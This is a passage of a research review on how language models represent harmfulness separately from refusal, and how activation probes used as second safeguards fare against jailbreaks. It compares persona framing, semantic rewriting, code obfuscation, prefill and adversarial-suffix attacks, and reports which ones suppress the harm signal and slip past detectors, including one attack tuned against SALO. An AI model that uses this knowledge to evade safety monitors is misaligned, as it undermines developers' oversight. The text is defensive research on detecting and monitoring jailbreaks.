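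Related evidence suggests that the signal does not depend on refusal training. Llorente-Saguer used a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in abliterated models and in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. The requests were plainly worded, so a probe could have relied partly on their vocabulary and subject matter.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It is a simple activation probe that classifies a request by whether the model's activation is closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a text classifier trained specifically to detect unsafe content.

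The test covered successful jailbreaks of the three types, harmful requests that the model accepted without a jailbreak, and harmless requests that it refused. Latent Guard was comparable to Llama Guard in accuracy or better. Its advantage was clearest on persuasion prompts and mistaken refusals. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts for Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 17.8%.

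All of those persuasion prompts were harmful and had already jailbroken Qwen2, so each guard's error rate on them is the share of harmful requests it missed after the model had failed to refuse. Latent Guard missed 25% and Llama Guard missed 82.2%. Latent Guard was the better second safeguard of the two, even though it is a probe that reads the same network the jailbreak had defeated.

This is one of the most encouraging results for activation probes, but the researchers chose the comparison to illustrate their method's strength, and it covers only one model and one type of jailbreak. Llama Guard's 17.8% is also easy to beat. A detector can score higher on harmful prompts by flagging more prompts of every kind. Latent Guard did well on harmless requests that models refuse by mistake, which suggests that it wasn't flagging everything, but accuracy on a few hard groups of prompts is a poor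 guide to its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

### Support from other models

Several later studies have found a similar separation by other means. *HARC*, by Chua and colleagues, derived harmfulness and refusal directions in models from five families. The degree of separation varied by layer and family. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were entangled at layer 12 but nearly perpendicular at layer 27. At the prompt tokens, the separation was clearer in Llama and Gemma than in Mistral and Qwen. A probe at the last instruction token may therefore still pick up much of the refusal signal if it reads a layer where the two directions are entangled.

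*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. The middle layers detected harm in much the same way in every language, but the model refused more reliably in some languages than in others, so the differences in refusal must have arisen after the model had detected the harm. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. It was also concentrated late in the network, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

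*SafeDepth* (2026) shows the same gap within a single prompt, in models that vary how much computation they spend on each token. A linear probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. In two worked examples, the probe strongly identified the prompt as harmful, but changing one later decision about which computation to run switched the final answer between safe and unsafe. This probe read the final token of the input, so harm can be readable there too, and the division between the two tokens is evidently a matter of degree.

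### Two confounds

Measuring harm at the last instruction token can mislead because, unlike the post-instruction tokens, this token differs from one prompt to the next. It might be a full stop, a question mark or an ordinary word. If most of the harmful examples ended without punctuation and most of the harmless ones ended with a full stop, subtracting the averages would give a direction that partly represents the full stop.

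Punctuation could also make the clusters and the cosine similarity misleading. It is much less likely to explain the inversion test, because there is no clear reason why a direction that represented only a full stop would make a model say that baking a cake could cause harm. Anyone who builds a probe at this token should still match the endings of the harmful and harmless examples, because otherwise a jailbreak might escape detection just by ending differently.

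The other confound is alarming vocabulary. Harmless requests that models mistakenly refuse tend to sound dangerous, like a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A direction that separates refused from answered requests may therefore partly represent alarming words. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, describes being misled this way. An early analysis found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and Kwon took this to mean that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm.

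Kwon then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 120 requests of each of four kinds, varying harm and alarming words separately:

| Requests | Share refused | Harm-probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 8% | 0.04 |

Removing the alarming words from harmful requests changed neither the refusals nor the probe's score. Refusal depended mainly on harm, and the low similarity had come largely from harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Kwon withdrew the claim of a separate feature. The third row still resembles what Zhao and colleagues found, because the model refused most of the requests in that row while the probe gave them low scores. But the harmless requests with alarming words all came from one test set and those without came from another, so other differences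 between the sets may have contributed to the gap.

### The harm signal feeds the refusal

These results suggest that the harm and refusal signals are distinct but connected. Adding the harmfulness direction is enough to make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusal must depend at least partly on the harm signal. Normally, the model detects harm first, and this leads it to refuse.

Another of Kwon's experiments supports this. Kwon forced the model's reply to begin with "I understand you're asking", after which the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. All 70 requests were harmful, so the presence of harm alone could not separate the two groups. The harm direction predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.64, meaning the model was somewhat more likely to refuse requests it represented as more harmful. The direction between the two groups' average activations performed about the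 same, at 0.65, although it was almost perpendicular to the harm direction. A linear probe trained on the whole activation reached about 0.85. The decision therefore seems to involve information beyond harm, spread over several directions. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used only 70 requests and one small model.

Whether a probe and the model's refusals fail together depends more on the order of the harm and refusal signals than on the angle between them. If a jailbreak interferes after the model has represented the request as harmful, it stops the refusal, but a probe at the last instruction token can still detect the harm signal. If the jailbreak prevents that representation from forming, it removes the signal both safeguards rely on, so the probe offers little protection.

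### Different kinds of harm

The singular term "harmfulness direction" can also mislead, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. They suggest that this difference could help explain why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests in one area sometimes makes it unsafe in many others. The training may weaken a refusal signal that all the areas share, though they have not tested this.

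Other work finds that categories of harm are related but distinct. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of many subcategories of harm. The probes' directions lay mostly in a low-dimensional subspace with one dominant direction. An analysis of the open model Olmo 3 7B, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, tracked such directions during training and found that they kept a shared structure but did not converge on a single direction.

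A probe that reads only the dominant direction should detect part of the signal in most categories, but it will be weaker on those furthest from that direction. For example, a probe trained mostly on examples about weapons might give a low score to a request for help with fraud, even if the model's activations clearly represent the fraud as harmful. The model could still refuse, because its refusal relies on a more general signal. If a jailbreak then suppressed that refusal, the probe would offer little protection even though the harm signal was intact. Training the probe on examples from every category it has to cover would reduce this risk.

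### Separable does not mean robust

Zhao and colleagues worked with models from 2023 and 2024, far smaller than today's leading systems. Chua and colleagues extended the analysis to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. After they adjusted for model depth, their measure of how cleanly the directions separate followed almost the same curve in the large and small Llama models. This makes it less likely that the separation occurs only in small models, but it is not evidence about the largest proprietary ones.

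The existence of the two directions may transfer between models better than the jailbreak results do. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave models with 1 billion parameters the same safety training and compared which jailbreaks worked on them. The rates at which two models answered each prompt correlated at 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in only 27% of comparisons between separate runs. Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal intact in one model may therefore need to be checked again in another, even if it was trained the same way.

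A harm signal that is separate from refusal can still be easy to suppress. Latent Guard missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts in its most favourable published comparison, even though nobody had designed those prompts to evade it. After Zhao and colleagues subtracted the harmfulness direction from the model's activations, the model's answer was that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. An ordinary user cannot edit activations, but a prompt that lowered the signal in the same way would keep Latent Guard from detecting the request, and it might well prevent the refusal too.

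## Which jailbreaks suppress the harm signal as well as the refusal signal?

Chua and colleagues compared three types of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B and found that only code obfuscation, which hides a harmful request inside a programming task, suppressed both signals in the prompt. Persona framing, which has the model play a character without its usual rules, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Semantic rewriting, which rephrases the request until it sounds legitimate, did the opposite. A probe that reads the harm signal in the prompt should therefore catch the persona prompts and miss the other two types.

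### Three attacks on one plane

Chua and colleagues computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how far other prompts' activations extend along each direction and plotted the results with harm on one axis and refusal on the other. Plainly worded harmful requests score high on both axes, and harmless requests score low on both.

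They then plotted successful jailbreaks, using one attack method for each type. The table gives the jailbreaks' positions at layer 27 of 32 and what those positions imply for a probe that reads the harmfulness direction.

| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Harm probe on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | Should flag it |
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed | Should flag it |
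| Semantic rewriting | Negative | Active | Should miss it |
| Code obfuscation | Near the harmless level | Near the harmless level | Should miss it |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Should let it pass |

The last column is an inference, because Chua and colleagues reported positions on the plane and not detection rates.

Under persona framing, the model answers the request, but the harm signal remains at the last instruction token, so a probe that reads it there can still serve as a second safeguard. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in some of the jailbreaks they tested.

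Jailbreaks that rewrite the prompt are much harder for a harm probe to detect. The rewritten prompts scored lower on the harm axis than harmless prompts did, so lowering the threshold would flag the harmless prompts first. A probe that reads the refusal direction should catch the rewritten prompts, so it would be the better second safeguard against this type of jailbreak, although the usual worry is that such a probe would fail together with the model's refusals.

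Code obfuscation suppresses both the harm signal and the refusal signal, which is the joint failure developers fear. The activations were nearly perpendicular to both the harm and refusal directions, and the prompts clustered with harmless ones. A simple probe that scores a·h + c·s, where h is the harm signal and s is the refusal signal, could not separate the obfuscated prompts from harmless ones with any choice of weights, because both signals are close to their harmless values. A trained probe might do better because it can use information outside the plane of these two directions, but it would need suitable examples to learn from.

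Code obfuscation, which suppresses both signals, drew less harmful replies than rewriting did on the small model. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the replies to each attack from 1 to 5, then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting averaged 0.47 and code obfuscation 0.35. On Llama-3.1-70B, the averages were 0.79 and 0.69, so code obfuscation's score almost doubled. They plotted the attacks only for the smaller models, so their results don't show whether code obfuscation also suppresses both signals in the 70B model.

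### The harm signal returns in the reply

A model that has not recognised a request as harmful might still recognise its own answer as harmful. To test this, Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: harmless answers, refusals, and harmful answers that they obtained by ablating the refusal direction. They then computed two new directions:

reply harm = average for harmful answers − average for harmless answers

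reply refusal = average for refusals − average for harmful answers

The harm signal returned strongly in the model's replies to persona and rewriting prompts, and these replies looked much like ordinary harmful answers. The change was large for rewriting, because the harm signal had been negative in the prompt. The refusal signal also rose, but Chua and colleagues argue that it rose too late to redirect a reply the model had already begun.

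Replies to code-obfuscated prompts were distinguishable from harmless replies, but their harm signal was only moderate. This may be because these replies are mostly code, while the harmful answers used to define the direction were ordinary prose.

The strength of this recovery is uncertain. For the plot of replies, Chua and colleagues measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, because different attacks express harm at different points. In practice, the position of the peak isn't known in advance. A monitor could take the highest score over the whole reply, but every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm on a harmless answer. The descriptions of code obfuscation also vary. It is moderately active on both reply axes in the plot, but the layer-by-layer averages for Llama give it a negative refusal score in the late layers. In their limitations section,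 Chua and colleagues say the model treats it as fully benign in both prompt and reply.

Even so, a probe on the reply should catch many rewriting attacks that a harm probe on the prompt misses. The model will have written part of a harmful answer by the time the probe detects the attack, so the service would need to withhold the text until the probe has scored it.

### How depth changes the picture

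In Llama, the harm and refusal directions are cleanly separated in the late layers, from about layer 20 to layer 28, but entangled around layer 12.

Moving a harm probe to another layer would not fix its failure to detect jailbreaks that use rewriting or code obfuscation. Persona prompts activated the harmfulness direction from about layer 12 to layer 28, as plain harmful requests did. Prompts that used rewriting scored below zero on that direction at nearly every layer, and code-obfuscated prompts stayed near zero at all layers.

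For the rewritten requests, the harm score was most negative in the first few and last few layers. Chua and colleagues suggest that these requests resemble educational questions, which the model represents as the opposite of harmful. But a model has done little processing in its first few layers, so a strong reading there may reflect something superficial, such as the prompt's final word or punctuation mark.

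In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, the cosine similarity between the two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no strong peak in the middle. Code-obfuscated prompts overlapped with harmless ones, as they did in the other model. The rewriting result is less certain, because Chua and colleagues place rewriting prompts at moderate to high values on both axes in Qwen in one passage but report a negative harm score for both models in another. If the first description is right, a harm probe on Qwen would have a fair chance of catching these prompts.

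### Why does rewriting work if the refusal signal is active?

In a plot by Chua and colleagues, rewriting got the model to answer even though the refusal signal was active in both the prompt and the reply. This contradicts their general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt.

One explanation is that something else outweighs the refusal signal. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied five Llama and Vicuna models under seven kinds of jailbreak to find the components that most directly raise the probability of refusing or agreeing. In Llama-2-7B, one attention head (the refusal head) mainly promoted words of refusal such as "sorry", and another (the affirmation head) promoted the words that open a helpful answer. The table gives both heads' activity under five of the attacks. Each head's activity is scaled so that 1 is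 its average on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on plain harmless requests for the affirmation head.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Semantic rewriting | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Persona framing | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Encrypted request in code | 0.48 | 1.00 |
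| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Rewriting left the refusal head as active as on a plain harmful request, but it made the affirmation head almost as active as on a harmless one. A plane with only harm and refusal axes cannot represent the affirmation head's influence. He and colleagues conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal components, but their figures for rewriting and suffixes on this model show no such suppression. The suffix result also differs from that of Arditi and colleagues, who found that the suffix sharply reduced the main refusal heads' contribution in a smaller Qwen model.

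Another explanation is that the model does start to refuse. He et al. found that some replies opened with an apology and then gave the harmful information anyway. When they translated the activations for a rewriting prompt into likely next words, refusal words stayed prominent up to the last layer and no affirmative words appeared. An attacker would still count a reply that opens with a refusal as a success if the harmful information came later.

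The choice of layer makes this explanation more plausible. Layer 27 of 32 is in the last fifth of the model. Arditi and colleagues left those layers out of their search because a vector there might represent only the first word of a refusal. An active refusal direction at that depth could mean that the model was about to write "I'm sorry", not that it would withhold the answer. Chua and colleagues could check this by plotting the replies that open with a refusal separately from the others.

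Both explanations support using a refusal-based probe against rewriting, at least on these models, because the signal is present in the prompt even though it doesn't control the whole reply.

### Does persona framing lower the harm signal too?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that nearly every jailbreak type they examined, including persona prompts, lowers the harm signal. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and focused on the types that worked well on each of their seven models. To compute the harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful request into a harmless one that kept most of its words and structure. This controls for vocabulary better than comparing AdvBench with ordinary chatbot conversations.

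They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at the end of the instruction. The similarity was clearly lower for successful jailbreaks than for the same requests without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. It was generally smaller when they computed the direction from all the instruction's tokens instead of the last one, though not in MPT 7B.

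The size of the drop is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak will succeed. A jailbreak based on poems caused one of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while a persona prompt worked on 97%. On Qwen1.5 14B, another persona prompt caused a comparatively small drop but worked about 96% of the time.

A jailbreak can lower the harm signal without defeating a probe. Suppose harmful requests average 0.6 on a harm score, harmless ones average 0.1, and the probe flags anything above 0.3. A jailbreak that lowers an average harmful request's score by 0.2 leaves it at 0.4, which is still flagged, but a drop of 0.4 would get it past the probe. Ball and colleagues measured how far jailbreaks lowered the signal relative to the plain request, while Chua and colleagues also compared the jailbreaks with harmless prompts. Their results need not conflict, because persona framing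 could lower the harm signal and still leave it well above the harmless level.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether the loss of the harm signal helps the attacks succeed. For each type of jailbreak, they calculated the average change it made to the activations at the last instruction token. They then subtracted that change from the activations of other jailbreaks that had succeeded. On Vicuna 13B, 2% of those jailbreaks still worked, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

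Next, they removed the harm component from each change before subtracting it. The remaining vector was much less effective:

| Model | Attacks that still work, full vector subtracted | Attacks that still work, harm component removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% |

Restoring the harm component was evidently a large part of what stopped the attacks in most of these models, but not all of it, since the remaining vector still worked better than a random one. In MPT 7B, the harm component made almost no difference.

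These experiments used the middle layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap most around layer 12. Ball and colleagues checked their harmfulness direction by adding it to harmless questions and confirming that the model refused them, but adding a refusal direction has the same effect. Some of the harm suppression they measured may therefore be refusal suppression, in which case the results overstate how much persona framing weakens a harm probe.

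Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, offer a closer look at a single persona prompt. They argue that averages over a whole type of jailbreak can hide what happened in a particular case. Their method, LOCA, starts with a request that the model refused and a jailbroken version that it answered. It changes the activations of the jailbroken version one feature and one token at a time, copying each value from the original request, until the first word of the reply matches the original refusal. To choose the next change, it estimates the effect of each candidate as

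(g·v) × ((x₀ − xⱼ)·v)

Here v is the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature, and x₀ and xⱼ are the activations of the original and jailbroken prompts at matching tokens. The vector g measures how a small change to xⱼ would affect the gap between the two prompts' predictions for the first word. The method makes the change that should reduce the gap most, then recalculates and repeats.

On Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight such changes in the early layers were enough on average to restore a refusal. The most useful changes there were mostly at the request's tokens, but by the middle layers they had shifted towards the template tokens after it. This fits the idea that the model processes the meaning of a request before it determines whether to refuse.

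The persona prompt asked for help acquiring illegal weapons. Two changes at layer 11 made the model refuse. At a template token after the prompt, one change strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests. At a punctuation mark inside the prompt, the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless programming requests. The jailbreak had therefore suppressed a harm-related feature, but at the template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal. A probe at the last instruction token might have been unaffected.

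This evidence comes from only one prompt, and the features are hard to interpret. At layer 3, the last of the five changes that restored the refusal strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja could not explain this result.

### The token a probe reads

He et al. also trained probes on every layer of their five models, and their result for rewriting was quite different from the one on Chua's harm axis. They built the training data from 200 AdvBench requests, each paired with a safe version. For example, they paired a question about stealing personal information with one about protecting it. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified plain requests with about 99% accuracy from roughly layer 10 onwards.

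He and colleagues then ran the probes on jailbreaks. The probes classified prompts that used nested fiction or encryption in code as safe at every layer of Llama-2-7B. They classified rewriting and persona prompts as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones. He and colleagues describe these results as a measure of how far each jailbreak deceives the model's perception of harm. By that measure, rewriting leaves the harm signal largely intact, but Chua and colleagues found that it drives the signal below zero.

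Differences in which token the probes read can explain much of this disagreement. He and colleagues read the last token of the whole prompt, which in a chat template is normally a post-instruction token. Activations there tend to reflect whether the model will refuse. When they translated two of their three kinds of probe direction into words, one end gave "Sure" and "certain" and the other gave "cannot" and "Sorry", so much of what their probes detected was probably refusal.

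If so, their results belong on the refusal axis of the plane, where they agree with Chua and colleagues on two of the three types: rewriting leaves the refusal signal active, and hiding a request in code suppresses it. The results for the third type, persona framing, agree less well. Chua and colleagues found that it suppressed refusal, but in Llama-2-7B the refusal head kept about three-quarters of its normal activity and the probes still classified the prompts as harmful in the last layers. The studies used different models and persona prompts, and either difference could explain the mismatch.

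The same point affects another of He and colleagues' findings. Across the five models, the more a jailbreak moved the probe's output towards "safe", the more it shifted the refusal and affirmation heads towards their pattern on harmless requests, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A probe that detects refusal would produce that correlation even if the harm signal at the last instruction token were untouched, so the correlation does not establish that the harm signal fails together with the model's refusals.

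### Attacks that leave the request unchanged

In a prefill attack, the attacker leaves the request undisguised and forces the model's reply to begin with words such as "Sure, here is". Kwon found that this reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

The attack cannot affect a probe on the prompt, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the forced words come after the prompt. These requests would therefore have the same position on the harm and refusal plane as plain harmful requests, high on both axes, even though the model answers them. In four small models, Kwon's harm probe gave the answered requests average scores of 0.91 to 0.98. Since the model answers almost every request under this attack, the probe's conditional miss rate would be close to its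 miss rate on ordinary harmful requests.

Forcing the model to choose an answer can also suppress refusal, but the effect on the harm signal is unknown. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared open questions about dangerous subjects with multiple-choice versions that required a single letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The instruction to answer with only a letter caused most of the loss of refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the change in similarity was much smaller and was based on few examples.

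The experiment measured the refusal direction and the probability of a word that opens a refusal, but not a separate harmfulness direction. It measured the similarity at layer 11, next to the depth at which Chua and colleagues found the harm and refusal directions most entangled in the same model. The low reading could therefore mean that the format suppressed refusal alone or both signals. Measuring the harmfulness direction at the end of the question, in a later layer, would help distinguish these possibilities.

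### The model and the wording matter as well

A jailbreak's effect also depends on the model. He and colleagues found that an encrypted request in code reduced the refusal head's activity to 0.27 in Llama-2-13B, but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B and 0.87 in Vicuna-13B. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama, and its refusal heads are in the same places as those of the Llama 2 models of the same size. A developer would therefore need to repeat the measurements on the protected model, even if a closely related one has already been studied.

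A probe can also give a low harm score because of its training data. Kwon's probe was trained on AdvBench requests and gave them an average score of 0.97. It gave only 0.49 to unsafe requests from XSTest, which are phrased differently but are not jailbreaks. Adding harmful examples from other sources to the training data made the probe more sensitive, but also raised the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding requests it flagged from 12% to 64%.

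Chua and colleagues also took their harmful examples from AdvBench, so part of the fall in the harm score under rewriting may come from the changed phrasing rather than from the model failing to represent the request as harmful. The same applies to code-obfuscated requests, which look even less like those in AdvBench. Chua and colleagues suggest including obfuscated prompts among the examples used to compute the directions.

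That would help only if the model represents the harm somewhere in its activations. A score near zero along one direction at one token does not rule this out, because the activation there combines the outputs of many attention heads. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) investigates whether a few of those heads might still carry a usable harm signal.

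## Where in the model does a harm signal survive a successful jailbreak?

Successful jailbreaks suppress some of the attention heads that respond to harmful requests but leave most of them active, according to *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. The suppressed heads are mostly in the first few layers, while those in the middle layers stay active. A probe that reads the middle layers could therefore flag a request that the model fails to refuse. But the researchers found these heads by tracing the refusal direction, so part of what survives may be the refusal signal.

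### Tracing the refusal direction back to single heads

Each layer contains many attention heads (32 in Llama-3-8B), which copy information between tokens. The layer adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much each head contributes to a given direction.

The researchers started with a refusal direction in the middle of each model, at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of Llama-2-7B. They computed it as Arditi and colleagues had, then worked backwards to find which heads feed it. If a component multiplies its input x by a matrix W, then

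(Wx)·r = x·(Wᵀr)

The left side measures how far the output extends along the refusal direction r. The right side computes the same number from the input, so Wᵀr is the input direction that contributes to r. Once a head's attention weights are fixed, it transforms the contents of the tokens linearly. The researchers could therefore repeat this step layer by layer to get a separate direction for every head. A head's score on a prompt is how far its output at the end of the instruction extends along that direction. The method leaves out the feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer, because they are not linear.

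The researchers scored the heads on three sets of prompts: ordinary tasks from Alpaca, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbroken versions of the same requests that the model answered. The jailbreaks included adversarial suffixes and AutoDAN, an automated method that writes fluent jailbreak prompts. About 10,000 attack samples yielded only 378 pairs of refused and answered requests for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

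These few pairs are the right ones for the question because the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken one, so the jailbreak must have caused the change. They are also the cases where a second safeguard matters. Most of the 10,000 samples did not meet these conditions, and a surviving harm signal would be unsurprising when the model refuses the jailbroken request.

### Suppressed heads and active heads

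The researchers compared a head's scores on two sets of prompts by measuring how much the distributions overlap, from 0 for completely separate to 1 for identical. They first kept the heads whose scores on harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than half. For each of these heads, they then compared the scores on plain harmful requests with those on successful jailbreaks. They classed the head as stable if this overlap was high. If it was low, they checked whether the jailbreak had lowered or raised the head's average score.

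| Effect of successful jailbreaks on the head | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | 43 heads | 80 heads |
| Lower score | 20 heads | 21 heads |
| Higher score | 19 heads | 17 heads |

Jailbreaks suppressed only about a fifth of the heads that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while the heads with higher scores were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6 instead of 0.5, Llama-3 has 45 suppressed heads and 51 with higher scores.

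The researchers then tested whether suppressing the vulnerable heads is enough to cause a jailbreak. They gave the models plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused, and pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal. Changing eight heads raised the share of requests that Llama-3-8B answered from about 0% to 95%, and Llama-2-7B answered 82%. Changing about 20 random heads produced rates of only 4% and 10%, respectively. In Llama-3-70B, changing eight heads made almost no difference, and it took about 40 to reach a similar rate. The experiment shows only that suppressing these heads is sufficient, so real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

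The signal in the middle layers survives but is weaker. Under successful jailbreaks, the average size of the heads' activity there fell by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3. When the researchers also suppressed the heads whose scores had risen, the remaining activity dropped by another 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. These averages don't distinguish heads that push towards refusal from heads that push away from it, so they only roughly measure how much useful signal is left.

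### The active heads respond to the jailbreak's wording

A head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads from each token, so the researchers could separate the effect of the original harmful request from that of the jailbreak text around it. The request had similar effects on both groups of heads, with medians close to zero. The jailbreak text lowered the suppressed heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the other group's by about the same amount.

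Much of these heads' activity under attack comes from the jailbreak's wording, which complicates the claim that they preserve a representation of harm. They may partly be detecting that a prompt looks like a jailbreak. Scoring them on harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates would show how much of their activity comes from the template alone.

A model can represent the form of a jailbreak without having learned to refuse. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found internal patterns that separated jailbreak prompts from benign ones in base models and in an abliterated Llama model. A probe that relies on these patterns could catch many jailbreaks that defeat the model's refusals, but it might also flag harmless role-play and miss a harmful request written in an unfamiliar form.

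### A detector tested on general benchmarks

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* also builds a detector from these signals. The detector compares each component's output along the refusal direction with that component's normal level on harmless prompts, then averages the highest results. It needs no gradient training, but its threshold was chosen on validation data. For Llama-3-8B, it averages the top 875 of 1,055 components, so it reads more than just the heads that survive jailbreaks.

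The detector was tested on ten labelled benchmarks, not on the successful jailbreaks used to classify the heads. It was scored by F1, which combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. With Llama-3-8B, the detector averaged 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a dedicated text classifier, and 0.797 for the model's own refusals. With Llama-2-7B, it averaged only 0.752, and on one set of adversarial prompts it scored 0.797, below the 0.832 for that model's refusals.

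The most encouraging result for a second safeguard came from Qwen-7B on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts, where the detector had an F1 of 0.907 and the model's refusals had 0.483. The detector must therefore have correctly classified many prompts that the model handled wrongly. But the conditional miss rate remains unknown, because F1 also counts harmless prompts and harmful ones that the model refused. False alarms are also a concern, since the detector for Llama-3-8B flagged 58% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, though the model itself refused 67%.

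### The refusal signal peaks before the end of the prompt

The surviving signal also depends on the token. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) located it with matched prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, a few layers and tokens at a time, and checked whether the model then refused.

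Copying activations at the harmful word had a strong effect on refusal from the early layers onwards. In the middle layers, the effect peaked at the token just after that word, weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations at the token after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% at the final token. An adversarial suffix placed after the request can weaken the signal at the end of the prompt, but it cannot alter activations at earlier tokens.

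Hu and colleagues used this finding to build a detector called SALO. It examines a window of middle layers across the whole prompt, looks for patterns spanning three layers and a few neighbouring tokens, and keeps the strongest match. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks. When they averaged over all positions instead of keeping the strongest match, detection of AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 100% to 0%.

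They set the threshold to allow 10% false alarms on XSTest, whose harmless prompts often sound dangerous. The reported detection rates cover all attacked prompts, including those that the model refused. The number of misses still puts an upper limit on the conditional miss rate, since at worst every miss was a prompt that the model answered. For Mistral-7B, which complies readily, these limits are informative:

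| Attack on Mistral-7B | Model complied | Linear probe detected | SALO detected | SALO's conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 55.4% | 71.0% | 96.5% | At most 6.3% |
| Prefill | 85.0% | 68.1% | 99.4% | At most 0.7% |
| AutoDAN | 96.8% | 32.0% | 98.8% | At most 1.2% |

The same calculation shows that the ordinary linear probe missed at least 67% of the AutoDAN prompts that Mistral answered. Both detectors read the same network, so where and how a detector reads it can matter a great deal. For suffix attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation can't rule out that SALO missed every request the model answered, because the model complied with only 11.7% of the prompts and SALO missed 14.6%.

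The prefill figures also suggest that token position matters. The linear probe's detection rate fell from 98.7% on plain harmful requests to 68.1% with prefill. Forced opening words cannot change activations in the prompt, so the probe was probably applied to a token after them.

Hu and colleagues also tested a detector that measured the last token's activation along a fixed direction between the harmful and harmless averages. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 0.4% of suffix attacks, while SALO caught 85.4%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the suffix, because the last-token detector caught only 13.3% of plain harmful requests at the same threshold. The drop is clearer on Qwen2.5-7B, where the last-token detector caught 50.4% of plain harmful requests and none of the suffix attacks.

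One experiment on Qwen2.5-7B counted joint failures. An ordinary suffix attack on 70 harmful requests produced harmful answers to 18 of them (25.7%). SALO missed one of those 18, or about 6%, so the model and SALO failed together on 1.4% of all requests. When the attack was also designed to lower SALO's score, it produced about five harmful answers, and SALO again missed one, or about 20%. Many of the prompts that evaded SALO had become so garbled that they no longer conveyed the harmful request to the model.

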